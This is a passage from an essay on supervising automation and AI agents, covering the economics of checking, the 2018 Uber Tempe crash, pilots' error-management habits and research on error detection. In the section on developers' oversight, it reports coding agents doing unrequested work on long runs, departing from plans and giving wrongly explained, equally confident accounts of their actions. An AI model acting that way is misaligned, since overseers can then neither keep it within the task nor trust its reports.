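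An average error rate can also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose 95% of the agent's changes are routine, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 5% are unfamiliar, with an error rate of 4%. The overall rate is about 0.3%, below the threshold, so a developer using the average would review nothing. But reviewing an unfamiliar change saves $240 on average. Reviewing only the unfamiliar changes would catch about 40% of all the errors for a twentieth of the cost of reviewing everything.

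The rule also leaves out skill. *The Institutional Window* models workers who learn from handling an AI's failures and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. To keep their skill, they have to work on at least this share of cases without decisive help from the AI:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. As π falls, the share h rises toward 1. In the model, h is above nine cases in ten for radiologists. Its value depends on how much people learn from confirming correct answers. If they learned as much from that as from handling failures, better AI would no longer raise h.

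### Paying people to stay watchful

The checking rule assumes that the person who checks also bears the loss from missed errors. In a company, the worker does the checking, but the employer bears most of that loss. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) modeled what happens when the employer can't see whether the worker is really checking and has to reward accurate results instead. In their model, the pay needed to keep the worker checking rises as the AI improves, roughly in inverse proportion to its error rate.

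A simplified version with the earlier numbers shows why. The employer pays a bonus, b, whenever a piece of work turns out to be correct. The AI is usually right, so a worker who never checks still earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability by only pq, so it is worthwhile for the worker only if b·p·q is at least k. The smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile is therefore k/(pq).

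| Share of AI work with an error | Average loss that a check prevents | Bonus needed | Average pay per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $600 | $500 | $480 |
| 5% | $300 | $1,000 | $980 |
| 1% | $60 | $5,000 | $4,980 |
| 0.5% | $30 | $10,000 | $9,980 |

The employer gains from this arrangement only when a check prevents more loss than it costs in pay, which here requires an error rate above about 9%. A check is worth its $30 cost whenever the error rate is above 0.5%, so at rates between 0.5% and about 9%, the employer won't pay for checks that are worth making.

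Employers might respond by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, found a similar effect in a model of investment projects, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker does nothing.

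No employer pays $10,000 for a $30 check, so the assumptions matter. In the simplified version, workers care only about money and effort, they know the AI's true error rate, and they can't tell in advance which cases it will get wrong. The employer can't observe effort, can't fine workers for errors they let through, and pays for correct results rather than errors found. If the employer instead paid a $10,000 bounty for each error found, the average cost would be only $30 per check at an error rate of 0.5%. But the worker would collect the bounty only once in about 333 checks, and would have a strong incentive to report doubtful errors as real ones.

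Workers often don't know the true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect people's effort, and so whether a better AI makes the combined system better. A worker who overrates the AI will check too little even if the pay is right. Bastani and Cachon's most practical suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones.

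### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat of the modified Volvo to monitor it and take over in an emergency. She had completed at least three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record and had recently received a performance award. She had already supervised the car's software on this route 73 times.

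A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened 23.5 minutes later.

On the second loop, the software had trouble identifying the pedestrian:

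| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
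| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to act during it. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software controlled the car, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

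The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. This gives a rough limit on how long an operator can look away, since anyone who looks away longer can miss the whole opportunity to respond. In the last three minutes before the crash, seven of the operator's downward glances lasted at least three seconds.

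The checking rule leads to the same conclusion. If watching costs $36 an hour, a death counts as a $10 million loss, and an attentive operator prevents 90% of otherwise fatal crashes, then watching is worthwhile unless such emergencies arise less than about once in 250,000 hours of driving. Uber had no basis for assuming that a prototype was that safe, especially when its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. By either standard, the failure to watch was complacency in the strict sense that Moray and Inagaki required.

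The operator's incentives were different, because watching the road meant missing the show and she was unlikely to get caught. Uber could observe her effort, contrary to the central assumption of Bastani and Cachon's model, because each car had a camera pointing at the operator. But managers rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events.

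The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to address complacency as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that this is backwards, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips and the word "complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Still, the operator chose to stream a show, which broke a rule that Uber had taught its operators. But even with so few video reviews, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine, which suggests that it treated the violations as individual misconduct when it had good reason to suspect that the job itself was contributing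 to them.

Uber resumed testing that December with two people in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

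## How supervisors anticipate errors

Supervisors can prepare for errors before they occur by working out where they are likely and arranging to be watching at that point, or at least to have time to respond. Experienced pilots do this often, mostly through habits that no manual describes.

### What training captains do

Thomas and Petrilli (2004) tried to document these habits in *Error Management Training*, the interview study mentioned earlier. They interviewed 14 airline instructors and check captains with between 6,000 and 17,000 flying hours each. In interviews of about an hour, the pilots recalled errors they had made or witnessed, set out the events on a timeline, and explained what caused each error and how they dealt with it.

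One habit is pre-action attention, or thinking about an action just before performing it. A captain gave the example of the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power on the ground. Crews normally switch it off as part of the drill after starting the main engines. Whenever this captain reaches for the switch, he stops to think whether the unit should be on or off. Experts perform familiar drills almost automatically, so without the pause they can complete a wrong action before noticing it.

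The captains also recommended doing things the same way every time, which seems to conflict with pausing to think. A routine helps people avoid skipping a step, but it also lets them go through the steps without thinking. One captain knew of two or three aircraft that took off unpressurized because their crews had set the pressurization panel wrongly and then missed the error in successive checks. Crews can keep the routine and still pause to think before moving a switch where the wrong action would matter.

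Supervisors also monitor themselves for signs that they might make an error. One captain described leaving his "comfort zone" when he feels rushed or suspects he has forgotten something. He takes this feeling as a cue to sit back and find the cause. But a heavy workload, which makes errors more likely, also leaves supervisors less attention for noticing that they are overloaded.

Pilots also set "gates", points by which the aircraft should have reached a certain state. One captain expects the pilot flying to have slowed down and selected the first stage of flap by about 15 miles out. If that hasn't happened, he asks how the descent is looking, and the other pilot usually realizes what is missing.

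Pilots can also use gates, or preset checkpoints, to monitor automation. One captain checks the flight computer's descent plan with mental arithmetic. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so going from 35,000 to 5,000 feet takes about 90 miles. With 60 miles left, the aircraft should be near 25,000 feet. If it is at 29,000, it is about 12 miles behind the plan, and the pilot still has room to correct it. Because the pilot worked out the figure beforehand, he can check it at a glance and is less tempted to accept whatever the instruments show.

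On night flights, some pilots carry extra fuel so they won't have to make a difficult decision immediately. Tired crews may also decline a more direct route to the runway when air traffic control offers one, and stay with the instrument approach they have already briefed, because accepting would mean planning a new approach while flying it.

These are experts' beliefs about what prevents errors. Thomas and Petrilli didn't measure whether pilots with these habits make fewer errors.

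### Planning for errors

Kontogiannis and Malakis (2009), in *A proactive approach to human error detection and identification in aviation*, gave this kind of preparation a more systematic form. Earlier research had treated error detection as something that happens spontaneously, either during an action or after its result appears. Kontogiannis and Malakis added two earlier opportunities, when people assess a situation and when they make a plan. For planning, they proposed three strategies:

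- identifying the uncertainties in the plan
- thinking out possible errors
- deciding in advance when and how often to review progress

In the descent example, a crew might note that the wind forecast is doubtful and that one of them could enter the wrong altitude limit into the computer. They might then agree to compare altitude with distance every 5,000 feet.

A simple calculation shows how often to review. Suppose each review takes k hours, errors arise λ times an hour, and every hour of work built on an error takes w hours to redo. With a review every T hours, an error goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the cost per hour of work is roughly

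k/T + λwT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2k/(λw))

If a developer's reviews take 10 minutes, the agent goes wrong once every five hours, and each hour of work built on an error takes an hour to redo, the best interval between reviews is about 1.3 hours. Even if errors were four times as frequent, keeping that interval would require only 25% more time for reviews and rework than the best interval for the higher error rate.

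The formula assumes that every review finds any error present. A supervisor who looks for the wrong kind of error will miss the actual one even in a well-timed review, so knowing what to look for probably helps more than knowing exactly how often errors occur.

Kontogiannis and Malakis's framework is a synthesis meant for designing training, and it doesn't by itself show that the strategies reduce errors. In *Managing emergencies and abnormal situations in air traffic control (part I)*, Malakis, Kontogiannis and Kirwan (2010) observed novice and experienced controllers in simulated emergencies and tested a related model of how controllers cope. Such a study can show whether a model describes what experts do, but novices may not benefit from being taught it.

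### What training has achieved

The European project ESSAI (2006) tested this kind of teaching more directly. Eight flight crews were trained in situation awareness and in managing threats, meaning hazards that crews should deal with before they lead to errors. Eight other crews did the same simulator sessions without the training. The trained crews improved at both skills on every measure, and their briefings were noticeably better. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small, and better briefings may not lead to fewer errors.

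Most trials of "error management training" test a different method with the same name, in which learners get little guidance, work on difficult tasks and hear that errors are welcome because they help people learn. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found that this method beat the alternatives by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.20 on tasks similar to those in training and 0.80 on tasks that needed a new solution. At 0.80, the average trainee does better than about 79% of the comparison group.

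This is promising for supervisors, who often face failures they haven't practiced. But 21 of the 24 studies taught people to use software or search databases. The method also showed no significant benefit on tasks that gave unclear feedback, although the difference between tasks with clear and unclear feedback was uncertain. People may learn little from silent errors because they don't know they have made them.

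Medical trials suggest a similar pattern. Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024), in *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, taught emergency medicine residents to read head scans. One group answered hard questions about each scan before seeing the explanation and got about half of them wrong. A second group answered easy questions, and a third received only the explanations. On unfamiliar scans, the first group scored 60.6%, the second 45.2% and the third 40.9%. On familiar scans, all three scored about 74%. However, the test came straight after an hour of training, and only 64% of the first group finished it, compared with 80% of the third, which may have inflated the first group's scores.

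Telling people that errors are welcome may matter less than the practice itself. Schmidt, Schauwinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Safety management within the scope of teaching practical clinical skills*, gave 430 students the same resuscitation course with different messages about errors. Afterward, 64% of those told to expect errors compressed the chest to the correct depth, compared with 41% of those told to avoid them. But most of this gap existed before the course, when the figures were 46% and 27%. The trial suggests that welcoming errors in training does no harm. In a review of simulation teaching, Low (2025) counts error management training among the beneficial features but calls for evidence from more kinds of tasks and learners.

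The experiment closest to testing anticipation is a 2006 study by Joung and colleagues, described by Keith and Frese, that trained firefighters with stories based on real incidents. Some read stories in which the commander made errors, such as underestimating the resources needed, while others read success stories. Those who read about errors then identified more problems in new scenarios. A supervisor might therefore learn to expect some failures by reading a good record of what went wrong for colleagues.

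### How developers prepare for an agent's errors

Developers who use AI agents have begun to prepare in similar ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. It identifies four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts writing code.

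One way supervisors anticipate errors is a priori control, which means setting limits before handing over a task. One developer keeps a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improves a file of standing instructions that helps the agent understand the code. Others keep the default settings. Several developers felt they had little control over what the agent did, partly because they relied on the prompt for each task and neglected standing instructions.

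In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out the approach together. Developers divide the work into small pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the most important lines themselves. One developer learned to plan this way after leaving agents to work alone, when an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. Before the agent writes any code, this developer now settles the product requirements, technical specification, interface design and implementation plan, in that order, using each document as a checkpoint rather like a pilot's gate.

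It is hard to know how much detail a plan needs. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write code for exactly that route, when a good solution would also let the user choose how long to stop. Developers can spell out such details, but at some point explaining them takes longer than doing the work.

Real-time monitoring, the third form, was rare. Most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One participant found that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Developers can plan for this by keeping runs short.

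The fourth form, post hoc review, came up most often in the interviews. How closely developers reviewed the code depended on its use. One approved every line of production software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might also have changed something else. To save time, they treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, or skimmed summaries of the changes.

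Some developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right. The training captain took unfamiliar discomfort as a reason to stop and check, but these developers had less knowledge to check with, so they mostly had to trust the agent's work.

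### Relying on the agent's plan

Several participants also reviewed the agent's plan carefully and then assumed the agent had followed it, which is much quicker than reading the code. One said the steps in between didn't matter.

A good plan makes some errors less likely, but an agent can depart from it, so a supervisor who reads the plan without checking the work can miss errors. Participants in the same study described agents that went off on tangents despite clear instructions. One participant estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and said the wrong explanations sounded just as confident as the right ones.

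The plan is more useful as a source of checks on the agent's work. If it names four files and the agent has changed nine, the developer knows before reading any code to start with the files the plan didn't name. This check catches only departures from the plan, so it misses faults within the four expected files and errors in the plan itself.

Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure whether any of this preparation reduced errors. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. People who hand over longer tasks may need to monitor much more.

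### Failures nobody has listed

Gates and lists of possible errors depend on knowing how a system fails. Pilots know a good deal about how descents go wrong, and the physics doesn't change between flights. Developers know less about how AI agents fail, and an agent can fail in ways that are hard to list in advance. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the limits developers set depended on the failures they had imagined or already encountered.

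Even a long record of an agent's work may leave out most of the ways it can fail. Suppose an agent can fail in 20 different ways, each affecting one task in 200. After 100 tasks, a developer who notices every failure will have seen about 8 of the 20 on average. The other 12 will account for 60% of future failures. After 500 tasks, the developer will have seen about 18.

By then, the agent may be running on a different model. A new version can remove some failures and introduce others, which leaves the developer's record partly out of date, with no easy way to tell which part. The developer may not have chosen the change. One participant used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had picked the model. The interviews didn't follow anyone through a change of version, so it is unclear how much of a developer's knowledge carries over.

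Some precautions work even if supervisors haven't listed the specific errors that might occur. Extra fuel gives a crew more time whatever causes a delay, and a block on deleting files works whatever led the agent to try. Some developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect anything outside. Small tasks also limit how much work a single error can spoil. These precautions have drawbacks, since fuel adds weight and an agent in a sandbox can't do everything a developer might want. They also do little about silent errors in the finished work. A sandbox can stop an agent from deleting a company's live database, but it no longer contains a hidden fault in the code once the developer approves that code for use outside.

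## How supervisors notice and identify errors

To notice an error, a person has to compare two things and find that they disagree. A pilot compares the altimeter with the assigned altitude, and a developer compares an agent's changes with the request. Which errors a supervisor catches depends on what they compare and how well they know both things.

### Four routes to detection

Kontogiannis and Malakis distinguish action-based, outcome-based, awareness-based and planning-based error detection. They were describing how people detect their own errors, but supervisors can use versions of all four to detect a machine's errors.

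In action-based detection, people compare what they are doing with what they meant to do. A skilled typist often knows that a finger has hit the wrong key before looking at the screen. This kind of detection catches slips early. It can't catch a mistake, because the action matches the person's intention and the intention itself is wrong, or a lapse, because there is no action to notice.

A machine's supervisor can use this route only if the machine displays its actions as it takes them, and the supervisor must still guess the purpose of each one. People often guess wrong even when they are watching other people. In *The Investigation of Human Error in ATM Simulation*, Isaac, Duchenne and colleagues (2002) collected 101 apparent deviations by air traffic controllers in simulated traffic. After interviewing the controllers, they classed only 17 as errors. Most of the others were deliberate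 adjustments, such as delaying an instruction to combine it with another on a busy radio frequency.

In outcome-based detection, people compare a result with the result they expected. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) analyzed 245 incident reports by airline crews. In one, a pilot who meant to preset a frequency on the second radio channel accidentally changed the active channel, and the crew noticed when that channel went quiet. This method can catch any kind of error that has a noticeable effect, but the effect may come too late. Another captain was waiting for automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose to land, unaware that the system skips them when the aircraft descends too quickly. The mistake became apparent when the aircraft landed very hard.

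Sometimes the equipment blocks a wrong action, so the person can notice the error without comparing the result to an expectation. One first officer tried twice to enter a restriction in the flight computer, which would not accept it, and then realized he was using the wrong mode.

In awareness-based detection, people compare their picture of the situation with the evidence for it. For example, one first officer began to doubt a position report the crew had already sent to air traffic control, investigated and found a problem with the clock setting. This kind of detection catches mistakes that rest on false assumptions. Kontogiannis and Malakis suggest looking for hidden assumptions, testing whether they are plausible and cross-checking data for reliability. These checks take time, and people rarely question an assumption while everything seems to be going well.

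In planning-based detection, people compare a plan with its goal and constraints. For example, a captain who regularly cross-checked the flight computer's settings realized that the aircraft would not meet an upcoming altitude restriction. This method catches mistakes while they are still easy to fix, but it misses slips made later, when someone carries out the plan, and any false information that the reviewer also believes.

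Alexander describes a study by Sellen that gives a rough idea of how often people notice errors in some of these ways. In 1990, 75 people recorded their everyday errors and how they noticed them. They noticed 39.5% from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. Another person pointed out 15.6%, and a physical constraint stopped 7.6%. The rest were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people detect them differently, often by being reminded. People can't record errors they never notice, so these figures don't show how often detection fails.

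### How evidence of an error builds up

*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) describes detection as a gradual accumulation of evidence. The supervisor has an internal model of how the process normally behaves and how much it varies. Observations always differ slightly from what the model predicts, partly by chance. The supervisor adds up these differences over time and reports a failure when the total passes a criterion.

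This explains why people notice large, sudden failures sooner. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1968 simulator study in which autopilots failed during the final approach to landing. When a failing autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures and took about 7 seconds to notice the others. When the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, they missed 39 of 216 and took about 16 seconds, because there was nothing to notice until the aircraft began to drift. In a 1997 study of 24 pilots, all responded to a violent roll within 5 seconds, but some took more than 4 minutes to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level.

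Checking a gauge repeatedly helps supervisors detect errors because chance variations tend to cancel out. If the looks are independent, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the number of looks. A supervisor with a d′ of 0.5 after one look would have a d′ of 1.0 after four looks and 2.0 after sixteen.

But supervisors also get used to a fault. Wickens and Kessel reasoned that the internal model gradually adjusts to the new behavior, so that the mismatch shrinks and people detect failures best after an intermediate delay. A simple formula illustrates this. Suppose the first second of watching gives a d′ of about a, and the mismatch then fades exponentially over a typical time of T seconds. If the supervisor gives old and new observations equal weight, then after t seconds

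d′ = aT(1 − e^(−t/T))/√t

In an invented example with a at 0.3 and T at 60 seconds, d′ is 0.9 after 10 seconds, peaks at about 1.5 after 75 seconds, and falls to 1.0 after five minutes. This illustrates how a fault that nobody notices early can come to look normal.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason predicted that people would catch their own slips quickly but often need outside help with mistakes.

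Alexander summarizes two laboratory studies that tested this, each with 16 people who thought aloud as they worked. In 1984, Allwood gave participants statistics problems. In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues had participants search a database, either in tasks of varying complexity or in repeated searches of the same record. Rizzo's group divided mistakes into rule-based ones, in which people apply a familiar solution to the wrong situation, and knowledge-based ones, in which they reason wrongly about an unfamiliar problem. The table shows the share of errors that participants did not notice.

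| Task | Slips | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics problems | 13% | 48% | Not given |
| Database, varied tasks | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Database, repeated searches | 5% | 6% | 32% |

The results from the statistics problems support Reason's prediction, as do the knowledge-based mistakes in the repeated searches. In the varied database tasks, however, people missed all three kinds of error about equally often, so slips are often easier to notice, but not always. Rizzo's group also counted lapses as slips, although lapses are harder to notice because a missing action often has no visible effect. In the incidents that Alexander analyzed, nearly half of the lapses that crews noticed came to light through routine checks, which prompt people to look even when nothing seems wrong.

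Bove (2002), in *Development and Validation of a Human Error Management Taxonomy*, found a similar pattern among trainee air traffic controllers, who made 250 errors in ten recorded simulator exercises. The trainees tended to notice their own slips of speech and action but rarely noticed their own poor decisions. An instructor often pointed those out. Often nobody noticed when a trainee forgot a procedure they had learned.

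People watching a task notice different errors than the people doing it. Bove describes a 1995 experiment in which pilots watched a film of a routine flight and tried to spot the crew's errors. They caught few, and most of those were mistakes, meaning errors in the plan rather than slips in carrying it out. One likely reason is that observers can't see what the crew intends, so a slip may look like a deliberate choice. People who supervise a machine are in a similar position. A developer may easily see that an agent's whole approach is wrong but miss that it has edited the wrong one of two similar files.

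### What incident reports leave out

In Alexander's sample of incident reports, 20% of the errors were slips, 41% were lapses and 39% were mistakes. Of the errors for which Alexander could tell who noticed, air traffic control caught 53% and the people who made them caught 24%. Pilots caught 14% of their own slips and 19% of their own mistakes. In laboratory studies, people usually catch a larger share of their slips than of their mistakes, but the difference between the pilots' two rates was too small to be reliable.

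Slips are probably underrepresented in pilots' reports because a pilot who corrects a slip within a second has nothing to report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 slips and 500 mistakes, and immediately catch 90% of the slips and half of the mistakes. That leaves 100 slips and 250 mistakes that might lead to a report. Slips were two-thirds of all the errors but are only 29% of those left. Any slips reported would also be ones that pilots didn't catch immediately.

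Bove's data show how much the choice of source matters. The table compares errors in the simulator exercises with errors that experienced controllers described in interviews about critical incidents. It leaves out errors that nobody detected.

| When someone detected the error | Simulator | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| During planning | 27% | 8% |
| During the action | 47% | 16% |
| From the outcome | 26% | 77% |

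Part of the difference may come from comparing trainees with experienced controllers. The two people who classified the interview cases also often disagreed about the stage. Still, the gap is large and in the direction we would expect if people mostly remember and describe errors that had consequences.

Errors that nobody notices also go unreported. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer counted 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. The researchers estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, but staff had filed 36 reports. A company that learns about an AI agent's errors only from incident reports will know little about errors developers catch at once, and nothing about those nobody catches.

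### Controlling a process and watching it

Supervisors rely on an internal model of how a machine behaves, and they may build a better model by doing the machine's work themselves. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s got conflicting results when they tested whether people who control a process notice its failures sooner than people who watch an autopilot control it.

In an early experiment by Young, people who only watched took two to five times as long to notice a change in how the system responded to its controls. Ephrath and Curry found the opposite in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977). Their 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside view. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither. Pilots noticed failures faster on a path the autopilot was controlling. According to Gawron, they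 missed failures only on paths they were flying by hand.

Wickens and Kessel suspected that the heavier workload of flying by hand might explain the conflict. They had five people either steer a symbol on a screen or watch an autopilot steer it, sometimes while doing a second steering task. People who steered by hand noticed changes in the system's response faster and were only slightly less accurate. The second task made detection worse in both conditions, but making that task harder had no further effect.

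The most useful experiment for training supervisors is reported in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982). Among 18 participants, those who controlled the system noticed changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. People who had practiced controlling it were also better at detecting changes when they later only watched, but practice at watching did not help people who later took control.

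People who steer a system may have an advantage in detecting changes in it because they get feedback through their hands. When the system starts to respond differently, they have to push differently and can feel the change. The evidence for this is mixed. In a 1980 experiment, a second steering task interfered with detection by people who were steering, while mental arithmetic interfered with detection by people who were watching. This suggests that the two groups relied on different information. But in 1978, Kessel and Wickens found that detection did not get worse with a joystick that had no resistance, which should have weakened the feedback.

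The other explanation is that controlling a system builds a better internal model of it. People who steer know what they have done, so they can predict the system's response closely. People who only watch can't easily tell the autopilot's corrections from the effects of outside disturbances, so their expectations are vaguer. The 1982 experiment supports this explanation, because people kept some of the advantage after they stopped steering and could no longer feel anything through their hands. They also relied on different cues than people who had only watched.

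Neither explanation accounts for Ephrath and Curry's findings with pilots. Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling helps when it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them, and Gawron finds this plausible. Landing an aircraft is far more demanding than steering a symbol. But Ephrath and Curry had tried to separate the effects of workload and control, and found that control mattered more.

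The kind of failure probably also mattered. The failures in Ephrath and Curry's experiment pushed the aircraft off its path, which an observer can see. In the other experiments, the system began to respond differently, which a person can detect more easily while controlling it. A pilot flying by hand may also correct a deviation as if a gust of wind had caused it, so the instruments keep looking normal. Wickens and Kessel noted that people tend to trust their eyes over their hands when the two conflict.

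These experiments therefore give better support to having supervisors practice a task by hand before they supervise it. They don't show that people should stay in manual control to notice failures. How far this applies to AI agents is uncertain. Developers who have written similar code should have a better idea of what an agent's code ought to do, but people in these experiments steered a symbol, which is a very different skill from writing code.

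### How the brain responds to a machine's errors

Researchers can also compare people's responses to their own errors and to a machine's using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The 2017 review by Somon and colleagues describes two signals that follow a person's own error. The first, the error-related negativity, peaks about 80 milliseconds after a wrong button press. It also appears when people begin a wrong movement but stop before pressing the button. The second, the error positivity, follows at around 350 milliseconds and only after a completed error. Most researchers link it to awareness of the error.

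When people watch a machine make an error, their brains usually produce signals similar to those that follow their own errors, but the early signal comes later, at about 250 to 270 milliseconds. The delay makes sense because people have to see and interpret a machine's action, whereas when they act themselves, the brain already has a copy of the command it sent to the hand. Many of the same brain areas are active in both cases, although areas that control movement are more active after people's own errors.

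The resemblance may be weaker in real supervision. Many of the experiments used human-like figures on a screen, or systems that people controlled by imagining a movement, whereas an autopilot or a coding agent has no body for the observer to relate to. Later work by the same group found that the P300, a signal of attention, was weaker when a machine made the error than when a person did.

Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) used a more realistic task in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*. Eighteen people watched a simulated aircraft turn left or right to avoid obstacles, and judged whether each of 300 decisions was correct. Errors produced a weaker immediate brain response than correct decisions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But errors increased theta activity, a slow brain rhythm that other studies associate with noticing errors.

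An EEG device for telling whether a supervisor had noticed an error would need a signal that behaves the same way in different tasks, and these results don't yet provide one. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because the machine was wrong 40% of the time and the display froze until the participant answered. Real supervision rarely offers both, and the signals may weaken when attention drifts. In one experiment in the 2017 review, the brain's response to feedback was smaller when people's minds were wandering.

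### Working out what is wrong

People who catch a slip usually know at once what they did wrong. Mistakes more often leave them with a vague sense that something is wrong. In Rizzo's varied database tasks, people noticed 57% of knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd, compared with 4% of slips. The person then has to work out the cause, and may get it wrong. In the 1968 autopilot study, some pilots noticed a failure but misidentified which axis of control had failed, and some disengaged the wrong one.

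Mode confusion is a common source of error when people supervise automated systems. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation behaves, and some aircraft have five or more modes just for changing altitude. A pilot who is wrong about the current mode expects the wrong behavior, and so may mistake normal behavior for a fault or overlook a real problem.

One captain in Alexander's sample abandoned an unstable approach below 100 feet and began to climb away. The flight directors, which display steering guidance, were off, and in those conditions the automation disconnects the autothrust, which controls engine power. The captain didn't know this, so he neither selected climb thrust nor switched the autothrust back on. The engines were still at full power as he began to level off, and the aircraft went too fast and turned late. The instruments would have shown the excess speed, but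 a captain who believed the autothrust was working had no obvious reason to connect the speed to it.

Alexander expected mistakes to make up a larger share of errors on highly automated aircraft, partly because more modes give pilots more ways to choose wrongly. In incident reports, mistakes made up 40% of the errors on those aircraft and 36% on conventional ones, a difference too small to support the prediction. These reports are a weak test, however, because they leave out many errors.

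People can also fixate on their first diagnosis and explain away evidence against it. In a 1981 study, 36 marine engineers made 86 errors while dealing with faults in a simulated supertanker engine room. About a quarter of the errors were wrong conclusions about what had failed. In another 13%, the engineers settled on a possible cause before they had finished observing the state of the system. They tended to act on evidence that fitted their expectations without looking for evidence that didn't.

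The most useful check is one whose result depends on which explanation is right. Suppose a test fails after an agent changes some code. The developer thinks it is 80% likely that the test is unreliable and 20% likely that the change is faulty, or odds of 4 to 1. An unreliable test might fail half the time, while a faulty change would make the test fail every time. If the test fails three more times in a row, the odds become 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, or 1 to 2, so a faulty change is now twice as likely. Tests that would pass under either explanation don't change the odds, though they may reassure a developer who has already settled on an explanation.

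Automated diagnosis doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gawron describes an experiment from 2000 in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults on a simulated ship. Some had a system that diagnosed the fault automatically, and others had one that made them enter the relevant readings first. Both systems gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the systems, students who had entered the readings also solved problems in a more structured way.

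People can stay fixated on a mistaken belief even when colleagues directly contradict it. Bove describes an air traffic incident in which a support controller saw on radar that a Boeing 767 was climbing above 28,000 feet and tried to alert the controller in charge of the sector. She replied that the aircraft was not on her frequency, although she had just spoken to its pilot and ticked its call sign on the paper strip in front of her. The support controller and the chief controller had to try several times before she told the pilot to take avoiding action. According to the incident report, her heavy workload may have been a major factor.

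## How supervisors recover and take back control

A supervisor who has noticed an error still has to correct it, often by taking over a task the automation was doing a moment earlier.

### Three ways to recover

In 1999 Kontogiannis published a review of how people recover from errors, *User strategies in recovering from errors in man-machine systems*. A scheme adapted from it has three types of recovery:

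- *Going back* returns the system to its state before the error, as when a developer restores yesterday's version of a file.
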